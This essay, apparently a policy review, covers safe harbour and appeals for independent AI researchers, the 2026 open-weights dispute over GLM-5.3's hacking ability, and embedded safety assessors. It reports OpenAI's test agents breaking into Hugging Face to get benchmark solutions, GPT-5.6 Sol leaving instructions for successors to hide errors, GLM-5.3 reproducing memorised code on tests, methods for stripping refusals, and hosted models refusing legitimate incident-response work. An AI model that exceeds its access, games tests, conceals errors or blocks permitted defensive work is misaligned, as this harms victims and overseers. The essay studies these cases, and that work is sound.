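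Some companies ran programmes that gave selected researchers free credits or deeper access. Applicants often heard nothing back, and many believed that knowing someone at OpenAI helped. Because the companies chose the participants, they could also exclude their critics.

The proposal compares the policies of seven companies as they stood in early 2024:

| Company | Legal protection for outside testers | Explained how it enforced its rules | Gave users reasons | Offered an appeal |
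| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Security research and academic safety research | Yes | No | Yes |
| Anthropic | Security research only, at its own discretion | Yes | No | No |
| Meta | Security research only, at its own discretion | No | No | No |
| Google | None | No | Partly | No |
| Inflection | None | No | Partly | Yes |
| Midjourney | None | No | No | Yes |
| Cohere | None, but it allowed adversarial testing if users reported the results | No | No | No |

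OpenAI added a protection for safety research in late January 2024, after reading a draft of the proposal, but Longpre and colleagues found it unclear which activities the protection covered.

### The promise not to sue

Besides suing for breach of contract, a company in the United States could try to use two laws against a researcher. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows lawsuits over unauthorised access to a computer. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. It was unclear how either law applied to tricking a model into giving a forbidden answer. OpenAI had already accused the New York Times of something like hacking because of how the newspaper probed ChatGPT before suing OpenAI over copyright.

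Under the proposal, a company would treat good-faith testing as authorised access and make no claim under section 1201. It would waive its own terms, but only for the research. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that the work was done in good faith.

In return for the safe harbour, researchers would test only the systems the company had listed and report flaws promptly. They would keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, and for longer if publishing them would break the law. They would not violate anyone's privacy or damage the service. A researcher who came across other people's data would have to stop, report it and delete every copy.

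Researchers would not be vetted beforehand. In a dispute, they would have to show that they had followed the rules, in court if necessary. Meta and Anthropic had reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide who was acting in good faith, and Longpre and colleagues consider it most important to remove that power. They are right, because a company could otherwise withdraw the protection whenever it disliked the findings.

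A developer's promise of safe harbour can't protect researchers from criminal charges. In some countries it may be a crime to prompt an image generator for certain illegal pictures, even to find out whether it will produce them. Only governments can make exceptions for such tests.

### The promise not to shut researchers out

A company could keep its promise not to sue and still close a researcher's account. Protecting researchers' accounts is harder, because the company has to distinguish researchers from other users who break the same rules.

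Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities, government bodies or non-profit groups could approve researchers in advance. Each organisation would use its own API keys and be responsible for any misuse by its people. The University of Michigan already played a similar role for outside research on Meta's social media data.

They also sketch an appeals process for companies that don't want to share control over access:

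1. The researcher registers a plan that gives their name, institution, API key, timeline and the forbidden topics they intend to test.
2. If the company's systems flag the account, staff look for a registered plan. If there is none, they may suspend the account.
3. If there is a plan, staff check that the researcher belongs to a recognised institution, that the flagged requests fit the plan, and that the researcher has followed the disclosure rules.
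4. If staff still have doubts, they may suspend the account, but they have to give their reasons to the researcher's institution or supervisor.
5. The researcher can appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, with a decision within about 30 days. The company can ask the researcher's department to confirm that it stands behind the work.

The company would keep the power to suspend accounts, but it would promise not to restrict research because the results might harm its interests.

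An artist working alone would fail the check in the third step, so this version would probably not have protected Southen, whose case is the best documented in the paper. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), published by the researchers' advocacy project disclose.io, describes the same problem in newer rules that favour "verified organizations". It recommends that developers define "vetted" publicly, so that people without an institution can qualify.

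### What computer security already does

Most of the proposal comes from computer security, where companies publish rules for outside testers and some pay for reported flaws. Longpre and colleagues took their definition of good faith from a 2022 US Department of Justice policy against prosecuting people for good-faith security research. Section 1201 also has an exemption for such research.

The disclose.io article points out that the Justice Department's policy gives researchers no enforceable rights, and that the copyright exemption is not a defence under other laws.

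Disclosure also works differently for language models than for ordinary software. A company can often repair a software bug within 90 days, but a model's tendency to give harmful advice may persist until the next round of post-training. The same trick may also work on models from several developers, so telling only one company can leave the others exposed. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, published in March 2025 by Longpre and a larger group, proposed a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems, company disclosure programmes that cover more than security and protect people who report flaws, and a shared way to send each report to every developer whose system might be affected.

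### Impostors, cost and dangerous findings

A criminal could claim to be a researcher, but under the proposal only people who followed the rules would have any protection, and a court would look at their conduct afterwards. This is a convincing answer for the promise not to sue, since a criminal would gain nothing from that promise. It is less convincing for the promise about accounts, because a criminal could still do harm through an account that stays open during a review.

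A 2026 case shows how hard it can be to judge whether research is legitimate. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, which draws on New York Times reporting, describes life scientists who hid their location and the purpose of their work. One wanted help with a grant proposal to modify the chikungunya virus and study how it spreads and evades immunity. Such research can have legitimate aims, and Anthropic said it couldn't determine what the scientists' aims were, but it closed their accounts.

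The proposed scheme would have supported that decision, because the concealment breaks its rules. It would have helped less against an openly registered virologist at a real university who had the same harmful aim. Anthropic also traced requests through a platform whose users included virologists with ties to military institutions, so a recognised employer is weak evidence of good intentions.

Vetting also costs money, but registration keeps the cost down because staff only have to review flagged accounts that have a plan on file. Suppose a company flags 10,000 accounts a month, 200 of them belong to registered researchers, and a careful review takes half an hour. Reviewing every flagged account would take 5,000 hours a month, and reviewing only the registered ones would take 100.

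The rules include a confidential period because publishing a flaw can teach others to exploit it. This period helps only if the company fixes the flaw in time. It also has a drawback, because other researchers can't check findings that circulate privately.

Longpre and colleagues say some of these objections need fuller answers and more evidence than their paper provides. They don't test whether safe harbours would increase misuse.

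### Copying a model through its answers

Companies also worry that outsiders will use a model's answers to train a rival. Anthropic bans building competing models with Claude, and the limits on Fable 5 were partly meant to enforce that ban. OpenAI, Google and xAI have similar terms. The licence for Meta's open-weight Llama 2 forbade using the model's output to improve other language models, but the Llama 3.1 licence of July 2024 allowed this if developers put "Llama" at the start of the new model's name.

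In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of extracting Claude's abilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. It identified the developers from technical traces such as internet addresses, so outsiders have to rely on its account of the evidence.

If the figures are right, each account averaged about 670 exchanges. An honest researcher may need far more. Searching for a one-in-10,000 response, for example, takes about 30,000 requests. The number of requests is therefore a poor way to recognise extraction, and a company that relied on it would flag researchers first. Links between accounts that look unrelated are better evidence.

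The safe harbour would not cover a company that extracts a model to build a product, since the proposal waives the terms only for research into how the system behaves. HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* lists duplicating an AI system to create a competing product among the acts that may not count as good faith. Academic work is harder to classify. A university group might train a small model on Claude's answers to measure how easily abilities can be copied, and then publish the weights. The group may have no commercial aim, but anyone could then use its model instead of Claude.

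### What companies adopted

In July 2023 leading AI companies promised the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report problems, but almost a year later the Federation of American Scientists judged that few had done so. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reviewed company policies and found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside testing. OpenAI's earlier change covered only part of what the safe harbour proposal requested.

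HackerOne, which runs flaw-reporting programmes for other companies, published a safe-harbour statement in January 2026 as a template for any organisation that owns an AI system. An organisation that adopts it promises not to sue over good-faith AI research and exempts that research from conflicting terms of use. The statement covers unintended outcomes as well as security flaws, so a test showing that a chatbot encourages self-harm could qualify. It binds only organisations that adopt it, and it does not include an appeals process or a promise to restore suspended accounts.

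*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent checks on AI companies, recommends that the law protect researchers from both lawsuits and suspensions, on conditions that a court or regulator could check afterwards. It adds that companies could publish explicit permission to test and promise not to retaliate without waiting for legislation.

### The request for a copyright exemption

Some researchers also tried to change the law. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions from section 1201, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the US Copyright Office. Supporters of an exemption must show that the ban is likely to hinder lawful uses of copyrighted works over the next three years.

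In 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption for research into bias in generative AI. The request the Copyright Office considered also covered sexually explicit and copyright-infringing output. Longpre, Ilona Cohen (HackerOne's chief legal officer) and representatives of copyright owners took part in the hearing in April 2024.

In October 2024 the Register, Shira Perlmutter, recommended against the exemption, and the Library of Congress accepted her advice. She acknowledged that the research mattered, but argued that the obstacles researchers faced came from companies' control of their own platforms, so "an exemption would not ameliorate their concerns", as Bloomberg Law's *Copyright Office Rejects Hacking Exemption for AI Bias Research* quotes her. Her reasoning holds for closed accounts, since a copyright exemption wouldn't require a company to reopen them. Law360's *AI Researchers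 Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reports that she thought legislators or another agency might be better placed to act.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* describes the Copyright Office's decision as partly favourable to researchers, because it suggested that several common testing techniques may not violate section 1201. Researchers who break encryption may still violate that section, and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act still applies.

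On 28 October 2026, the Register of Copyrights announced that she intended to recommend renewing every existing exemption except one for repairing medical devices, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). If renewed, the exemption for security research would last until October 2030. The Office is taking comments on requests for new exemptions until March 2027.

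### Suspensions and laws in 2026

Apart from the life scientists, the suspensions that drew press attention in 2026 mostly involved ordinary customers and developers. In April, the Argentine financial company Belo lost more than 60 Claude accounts, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO And Issues Warning*. Anthropic wrote in its notice that staff had reviewed the automated findings, but didn't say which rule Belo had broken. Belo got its accounts back after its technology chief complained publicly. He called the suspension a false positive. Anthropic offered an appeal form, an improvement on 2024, when Longpre and colleagues found no appeals process.

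In November, a user claimed that OpenAI had banned an account for using its coding tool to examine the software in Samsung televisions. An OpenAI engineer replied that the tool allowed such work and that the blocks were largely accidental, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads*. Many security researchers also find flaws by taking software apart, so the same mistake could stop their work.

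Suspensions were a particular problem at Google because one account can hold a person's email, photographs and access to its AI models. After developers complained of losing entire accounts, Google said on 30 November that it normally warns people who misuse Gemini and then disables only that service. TechRadar's *‘I'm not risking my Gmail account’* reports that it also rewrote the terms of its programming tool Antigravity to limit suspensions in the same way. A researcher who tests Gemini's refusals now risks less, but can still lose access to the model they are studying.

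The disclose.io article reviewed ten bills on advanced AI in seven US states and found no safe harbour for good-faith security research in any of them. Four of the bills had become law by August 2026. Connecticut's law comes closest, because it defines a cyberattack as access without authorisation, which excludes tests that a system's owner has approved. At the federal level, draft guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology recommends a safe harbour for outside safety researchers, but the guidance is voluntary, and the agency had not published a final version by August.

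## The 2026 dispute over open weights

Two events in 2026 gave each side of the dispute over open weights a case to cite. In July, Hugging Face was investigating a break-in on its own servers when Anthropic's models refused much of the work, showing that safeguards meant to stop attackers can also block defenders. Its staff turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai (Zhipu AI in China). Two months later, Anthropic warned that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, had significantly increased what malicious hackers could do.

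### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts a large public library of models and datasets. Over a weekend in July, AI agents entered its internal network through a malicious dataset, stole login credentials and moved between several groups of machines. The company used its own AI agents to study the intruders' activity log of more than 17,000 events. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's agents took hours to reconstruct the timeline, identify the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoys, work that usually takes days.

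Hugging Face staff had first tried leading commercial models through their APIs. The analysis required sending a model large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines.

Hugging Face's disclosure, published on 16 July, did not name the commercial models. A later company report did, and Fortune (2026) quotes its statement that Anthropic's Opus and Fable "refused a large part of that work". The models apparently did some of it, although Hugging Face had first reported only that the attempt did not work. The disclosure includes neither the refused prompts nor a comparison of the models' answers. It is good evidence that the safeguards obstructed a legitimate investigation, but not that GLM-5.2 was better at the analysis.

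The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had finished testing GLM-5.2 a week earlier. CAISI rated its cyber abilities as similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, and found that its safeguards let it help develop software attacks. Critics of open weights worry about this permissiveness, which also made GLM-5.2 useful to Hugging Face.

Running the model in-house also kept the stolen credentials and the attackers' data inside the company, which a hosted model couldn't do even if it refused nothing. Hugging Face advises other companies to choose a capable model they can run themselves and to test it before an attack. It also wrote that its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Small companies may find the advice expensive to follow. One reader asked under the disclosure whether a much smaller model would do, and another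 replied that GLM-5.2 runs on four "sparks", apparently Nvidia's desktop AI computers.

When Hugging Face published its account, it didn't know whether the attackers had used a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight one. It was neither, and the following week OpenAI announced that the agents were its own, running a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. OpenAI said the models had guessed that Hugging Face might hold the test's solutions and had broken in to get them. ChinaTalk describes the investigation that two outside safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, published in August.

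Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, points out that an American model attacked an American company and a Chinese model helped defend it. The incident counts against the claim that closed models are the safe ones, since keeping the weights secret did not prevent this attack. But it provides little evidence about how often criminals misuse open models, because no criminal was involved.

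### GLM-5.3's hacking ability

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August. Z.ai had trained the model to find security flaws by giving it practice tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). At first only selected security partners could use it. traeai quotes Z.ai's warning that these abilities "create clear dual-use risks", meaning they help attackers as well as defenders. Z.ai promised full access in two weeks, and noze's *GLM-5.3* reports that it published the weights on 25 August, three days early.

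On 29 September Anthropic published its own tests of the model. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, compare it with Claude Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic had announced about five months earlier and offered only to selected defenders. An exploit, the main thing these tests measure, is a working attack that takes advantage of a flaw in software. Z.ai and the security company Irregular also published results:

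| Test | Who ran it | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CyberGym: find and confirm known flaws | Z.ai | 84.5% | Mythos 5: 83.8% |
| ExploitBench: overall score | Z.ai | 54.4% | Mythos 5: 78.0% |
| ExploitBench: complete exploits | Anthropic | 50 of 410 attempts | Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 |
| Taking control of a program, on 100 tasks from open-source projects | Anthropic | 4% | Mythos Preview: 6% |
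| Simulated attacks with many steps | Irregular | 3 of 13 scenarios | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10, in a different test |

The two ExploitBench rows differ so much because the overall score apparently gives credit for partial progress. For example, Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 32% when CAISI tested it jointly with the UK's AI Security Institute in July. Yet it never ran code of its choosing, the most severe outcome, on any of the 41 tasks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. GLM-5.3's 50 complete exploits are therefore a real advance over earlier open models.

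The results also show no clear difference between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview on this test, since chance could easily produce a gap of six successes in 410 attempts. The evidence from the 100 open-source tasks is weaker. GLM-5.3 solved four and GLM-5.2 solved none, but if the two models were equally good, a split of four to none would still occur about one time in eight.

By September, Mythos Preview was no longer the strongest closed model. In the July tests, the most capable closed models, with their safeguards off, ran code of their choosing on an average of 20 of the 41 ExploitBench tasks. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, equivalent to about five of 41 tasks. The testers may have given the models different tools or time limits, but a fourfold difference suggests that Anthropic's choice of comparison made GLM-5.3 look closer to the leaders than it was.

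Anthropic also had its own researchers work with the model. In one session, GLM-5.3 found several previously unknown flaws in a web browser and combined them into an attack that could read files on a visitor's computer. This took less than an hour of a researcher's attention and about a day of the model's work, according to Kumari (2026) in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. In another session, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash built an attack from two flaws that were already public. The researcher spent 20 minutes on it, and the model's eight hours of work would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

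An Anthropic security researcher chose the targets and could recognise a promising result, so these sessions show how much expert time the model can save, but not what a beginner could do with it. Anthropic reported the browser flaws to the software's maintainers, as a defender with the same model could have done.

Irregular's October tests are the closest thing to an independent check. GLM-5.3 refused none of the 13 scenarios and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) also describes a weakness in the test methods. In separate tests on open-source programs, Irregular found that code the model had memorized in training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs it examined. GLM-5.3 kept reproducing such code even when told not to.

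A model that remembers the original version of a program can spot a planted flaw by comparison, which is much easier than finding a new one. Irregular had seen closed models do this too, so it may not change the ranking. But high scores on open-source code, including Anthropic's 100 tasks, may overstate how well any of these models would do on software they have never seen. The new browser flaws are better evidence of that ability than the benchmark scores.

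### What a developer gives up with the weights

Anthropic mainly objects to the form of the release. GLM-5.3 refused a plainly malicious request from Anthropic's testers, but two simple techniques that didn't change the weights got it to take part in 64% and 92% of cases, and a version with altered weights took part in every case. None of these methods worked on Claude with its safeguards on.

The Japanese technology site ITmedia cautions in *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ* that those percentages come from different conditions, so they don't mean that GLM-5.3's safeguards always fail. The comparison with Claude also covers only the techniques Anthropic tried, and other methods have worked against Anthropic's classifiers.

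The altered version matters more, because no outsider can make one from Claude. ITmedia reports that making it took about 2,200 processor-hours, or $4,400. The altered model refused 3%, 2% and 12% of the requests in three sets of harmful requests. Before the change, it had refused more than 90% in at least two of those sets. Its science scores stayed the same, and its scores on part of the cyber tests fell by only a few per cent. Several developers published altered copies of GLM-5.3 within days of its launch, so most users could avoid the cost of making their own.

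Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* calls the result unsurprising, since altered open models have long been common and some security testers use them for simulated attacks. Because altered models are so common, an open model's refusals are even less useful as a safeguard. Anyone deciding whether to publish weights should assume that someone will remove the refusals.

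Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June and brought it back with a new classifier, but Z.ai can do neither for copies of GLM-5.3 that people have already downloaded. It also can't see how those copies are used, so a hacker running one on a private machine leaves Z.ai none of the traces that Anthropic used to identify the companies it accused of copying Claude.

Defenders and researchers also value this permanence. Hugging Face's copy of GLM-5.2 can't start refusing the company's requests after an update, and nobody can retire it six months later.

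### Has anyone been harmed?

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked on Ai2's Olmo models, published a reply to Anthropic on 6 October. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) summarises his argument that, more than a month after the weights were released, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models.

A month without a reported serious break-in weakens the claim that disaster would follow at once. It can't show that the model is harmless, because victims rarely learn which model an attacker used, and a month is little time to discover, investigate and report a serious break-in. Hugging Face knew AI agents had attacked it but couldn't identify the model until OpenAI came forward.

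Cost may be a stronger reason for doubt. Tom's Hardware argues that running an altered GLM-5.3 at a useful speed takes an enormous amount of computing. The $20.40 price was for a session with the smaller Flash model on Z.ai's own service, which spreads the cost of its machines over many customers, so it doesn't contradict this. An attacker who wants privacy has to buy or rent the hardware. That expense rules out many amateurs, but not governments or well-organised criminals.

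Other sceptics say that hackers didn't need GLM-5.3. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) noted in June that researchers could already find many of the flaws that Mythos found without such a model. The security company Aisle, which was advertising its product, also claimed that its AI agents outperformed Mythos on several tests. Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* takes the danger of open models seriously but reaches a similar practical conclusion, that the debate should move beyond keeping the best models away from attackers. That advice is hard to dispute for GLM-5.3, which is already on other people's machines, though it remains open to debate for later models.

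### OpenAI's worst-case test

OpenAI had faced the same decision in 2025, before it published the weights of gpt-oss. Its researchers assumed that someone would deliberately retrain the model for harm, and first retrained it that way themselves. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how they made gpt-oss as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they rewarded it for succeeding at tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking exercises where the goal is to find a hidden text.

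They then compared the retrained model with closed and open ones. It did worse than o3, a closed reasoning model that OpenAI had already rated below its "High" risk level in both subjects. Compared with other open-weight models, it may have been slightly better in biology but was not a substantial advance overall. OpenAI says these results contributed to its decision to publish.

The study rightly measures the model without its refusals, since the weights are open. It can only partly predict the worst case, because one team worked for a limited time with 2025 methods, while the weights will remain available to people with better methods. OpenAI also judged its own release against a threshold it had set.

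By this standard, the relevant questions are how capable GLM-5.3 is without its refusals and how much it adds to what anyone could already download. The percentages for bypassing its safeguards hardly matter. GLM-5.3 adds more to what was already available than gpt-oss did. Kimi K3 never succeeded in running its own code on ExploitBench in July, and GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 12% of attempts soon afterwards. Z.ai did delay the release by two weeks for more safety testing, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

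### How far open models trail closed ones

The UK's AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as two earlier closed models: Opus 4.6, from February, on narrow cyber tasks, and Opus 4.5, from November 2025, on longer simulated attacks. The gap was therefore four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. In an estimate published on 17 September, CAISI put the gap for GLM-5.3 at about four months on its combined cyber tests.

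Such figures are most favorable to open models on the day one is released. The gap then widens until the next open release, because closed developers keep releasing models. A few months can also mean a large difference in ability. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model in September, completed nine of ten scenarios in Irregular's tests. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 in a different set.

For ordinary users, however, the gap may be smaller than four months or even reversed. CAISI's comparison included American models that only vetted organisations can use. Other users get Fable 5, which blocks or reroutes many cyber requests. GLM-5.3 may well have been the strongest model available to them for hacking work, legitimate or not.

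Progress on cyber tasks also isn't a measure of general ability. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, a December 2025 model that is two months older than the one GLM-5.2 matched on cyber tasks.

### What each side sells

In July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies signed a letter supporting open weights. They had commercial reasons to do so. Nvidia sells the chips that people need to run a downloaded model. Microsoft rents out the computers, although it also sells access to OpenAI's closed models. Meta has published its own weights for years. Hugging Face's business depends on sharing models, so its story about GLM-5.2 was advertising as well as useful advice. Z.ai gains customers abroad from a model that anyone can adopt.

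The companies that warn about open models sell closed ones. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote on 17 August that open-weight models with cyber skills near the state of the art would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", and linked to GLM-5.3's launch page. OpenAI's own agents had broken into Hugging Face the month before. Anthropic is preparing to go public, Tom's Hardware notes, and a free model nearly as good as its best one threatens its business. The site also reports that Anthropic released two new models days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress at the frontier.

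Lawfare repeats an Axios report in which one unnamed source close to the Trump administration says that the leading AI companies or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months. Anthropic's September post makes a narrower request, according to Kumari. Anthropic wants governments to independently test sufficiently capable models, including GLM-5.3's successors, and developers to put safeguards around those with advanced cyber abilities.

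A commercial motive doesn't make a test result wrong. Anthropic said its findings on GLM-5.3's abilities broadly matched those of CAISI, which has no model to sell. Commercial interests matter more on questions the evidence doesn't settle, such as how much harm the release will cause.

The US government has treated Chinese open models partly as copies of American ones. A White House memorandum of 23 April 2026 says that models built by secretly distilling American ones don't match the originals' full performance, but only "appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks" at a fraction of the cost (quoted in Lebovic, 2026, *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*). Lebovic argues that this was true until recently, and gives the cyber abilities of GLM-5.1, an earlier Z.ai model, as a counterexample. The argument has support from Dean Ball, who now works on strategy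 at OpenAI and doubted that distillation could explain Kimi K3's performance.

CAISI's reports are more measured and only describe what the Chinese models can do. By contrast, *Red Lines* (2026), a think-tank paper from June, calls Chinese advanced AI "a serious and growing threat" to American national security and counts at least seven Chinese developers that have released formidable systems as open weights. The commercial and security concerns about these models conflict. If the models are only cheap imitations, their release is a problem for American companies' profits. If they are as capable as CAISI found, they are a security problem, and banning their use in the United States would mainly deprive American defenders of them, since attackers elsewhere would keep their copies.

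### Staged release and government testing

Z.ai, a developer of open models, tried a compromise by planning to delay the release of its weights for two weeks. The weights came out three days early, so its security partners had a head start of about 11 days. That is enough time to test the model but not to repair the software it can attack, because repairs often take longer than the usual 90 days.

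Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview worked as a much longer delay. Vetted defenders used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software before a comparable open model arrived about four months later. Their head start was therefore roughly as long as the gap between closed and open models, and future head starts will shrink if that gap does.

A longer stage would also let governments test a model while its release could still be stopped. CAISI finished its GLM-5.2 assessment 22 days after the weights were released, and published its GLM-5.3 assessment after 23 days. If Z.ai had given CAISI access when it announced GLM-5.3 and waited four weeks, the results could have informed the decision on whether to release the weights. This would require cooperation between a Chinese company and an American agency, and Z.ai might reasonably fear giving the agency an argument for a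 ban.

### Weights for vetted researchers, and older models

Another option is to give the weights only to approved researchers and offer the public a hosted version with filters. But a single leak would permanently undo this restriction. In early 2023 Meta gave the first Llama models to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week the weights were circulating on the internet. Casper and colleagues proposed running the analyses on the developer's own machines, which would avoid handing out copies.

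Vetting would also have helped Hugging Face only if the company had been approved before the attack. OpenAI and Anthropic both have more permissive cyber models for selected customers, but a company that has just discovered intruders can't wait for its application to be reviewed. Approving in advance everyone who may need to investigate a break-in would cover a large part of the economy, and some of those approved would misuse their access.

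Closed developers could instead publish their older models once open ones have overtaken them. AISI estimates that an open model had matched Opus 4.5's cyber abilities by June 2026, so publishing Opus 4.5's weights now would add little to what an attacker can already download. Researchers would gain a lot, because they could repeat experiments on a commercial model, something that will soon be impossible with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

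The developers have reasons to refuse. Weights reveal a model's size and design, parts of which may still be in use in current products, and a rival could build on the weights. The safety argument also holds only for abilities that someone has compared. An old model could be worse than the open ones at hacking but better at biology, so each release would need a test like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss.

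### A risk test for open weights

That test could become a general rule. Before publishing a model, a developer would remove its refusals, train it to be as capable as possible in the dangerous subjects, and publish it only if it stayed below an agreed level of ability. The July and September results suggest that such a rule could distinguish between models, since a limit based on arbitrary code execution in ExploitBench would have allowed the release of Kimi K3 and blocked that of GLM-5.3.

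The capability limit for release should be fixed in advance. If developers only had to show that a model added little to those already public, each release could pass by being slightly stronger than the last, and after ten releases the total increase could be large. But a fixed limit could forbid a model long after equally capable ones had become widely available, when stopping it would protect nobody. OpenAI sensibly compared gpt-oss with both a fixed limit and existing open models, but a company that applies the rule to itself can choose whichever comparison gives the answer it wants.

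A rule of this kind doesn't bind developers in countries that haven't adopted it. Z.ai's warning about dual-use risks and its short delay suggest that it has some concern about the problem, but its competitors might release first.

Anthropic's request that developers put safeguards around capable models is hard to apply to weights that anyone can change. Filtering the training data holds up better than refusals do once people can modify the model, as O'Brien and colleagues showed for biological threats. Filtering would probably work less well for hacking, because finding flaws in a program draws on the same knowledge as writing and repairing programs. A developer can still leave out special training in hacking. Z.ai deliberately gave GLM-5.3 that training. Without it, the model would have been less useful to attackers, but also to the next company in Hugging Face's position.

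## Outside assessors inside the AI companies

Z.ai has released the weights of GLM-5.3 and can't take them back. A developer that wants outside scrutiny without that risk can keep its weights private and give a few chosen people far more access than its customers get. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to go further than before by letting outside assessors work inside the company.

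### Structured access

Toby Shevlane, an AI governance researcher, named the general idea structured access in 2022. He defined it as "a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user". The developer arranges the interaction so that the user can't do harm with the system or escape the limits by copying or modifying it. A chatbot with filters already fits this definition. Researchers would get more access, but only as much as their project needs.

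In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) reviewed published safety research and interviewed AI researchers to find out what access to models outside researchers need. People who test what a model can do mostly needed only to prompt it and read its answers, preferably after some fine-tuning. People who study how a model works often had to read and change its internals. Some researchers had dropped projects for lack of access, including studies of behaviour that appears only in the most capable systems.

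Bucknall and Trager proposed a "research API" for trusted researchers. An AI company would tell them exactly which model they were using and how it was trained. It would also show them the model's probabilities, keep old versions running, let them fine-tune, and offer families of related models for comparison. OpenAI has since reduced access to probabilities and fine-tuning in its ordinary API. In 2026, companies offered deeper access to a handful of organisations.

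### From the September promises to the November terms

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to hosting independent evaluators with employee-level access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same.

Outside testers had long complained that companies showed them a model only in its final version, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is too late:

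- A model can do serious damage while only the company uses it, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face.
- Much of the risk depends on the company's monitoring and its response to alarms, which nobody can examine by questioning a model.
- A model that recognises a test may behave differently from usual.

Problems can also start during training. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* describes an OpenAI finding that GPT-5.6 Sol, while still in training, began leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors from users. Someone with the training records might find those instructions, while someone testing only the finished model would have to catch it hiding an error.

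On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors. METR is a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do by themselves, and Apollo Research specialises in studying models that secretly work against their developers' aims. Transluce is a non-profit research laboratory, and Goodfire sells tools for examining a model's internals. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said the programme also supports its commitments under a White House accord on independent assessment of safety controls.

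| Assessor | Question | Models and data | What it can publish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research: six people for four months | Do models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment and controls? | Selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems | Two reports, after redactions |
| METR: one training run in the first phase | Did OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run produce misbehaviour that its own tests missed? | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Findings, after redactions |
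| Transluce: six weeks from early December | How good are OpenAI's own alignment tests? | A handful of models, their raw reasoning, selected tests, many transcripts, safety documents | A report on released models only, after redactions |
| Goodfire: researchers placed at OpenAI | What do a model's internals reveal about problems in training? | Model internals, examined on Goodfire's platform | Findings as the work goes on, though mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

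Apollo can also see relevant code and the rewards that models received in training. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it looks bad.

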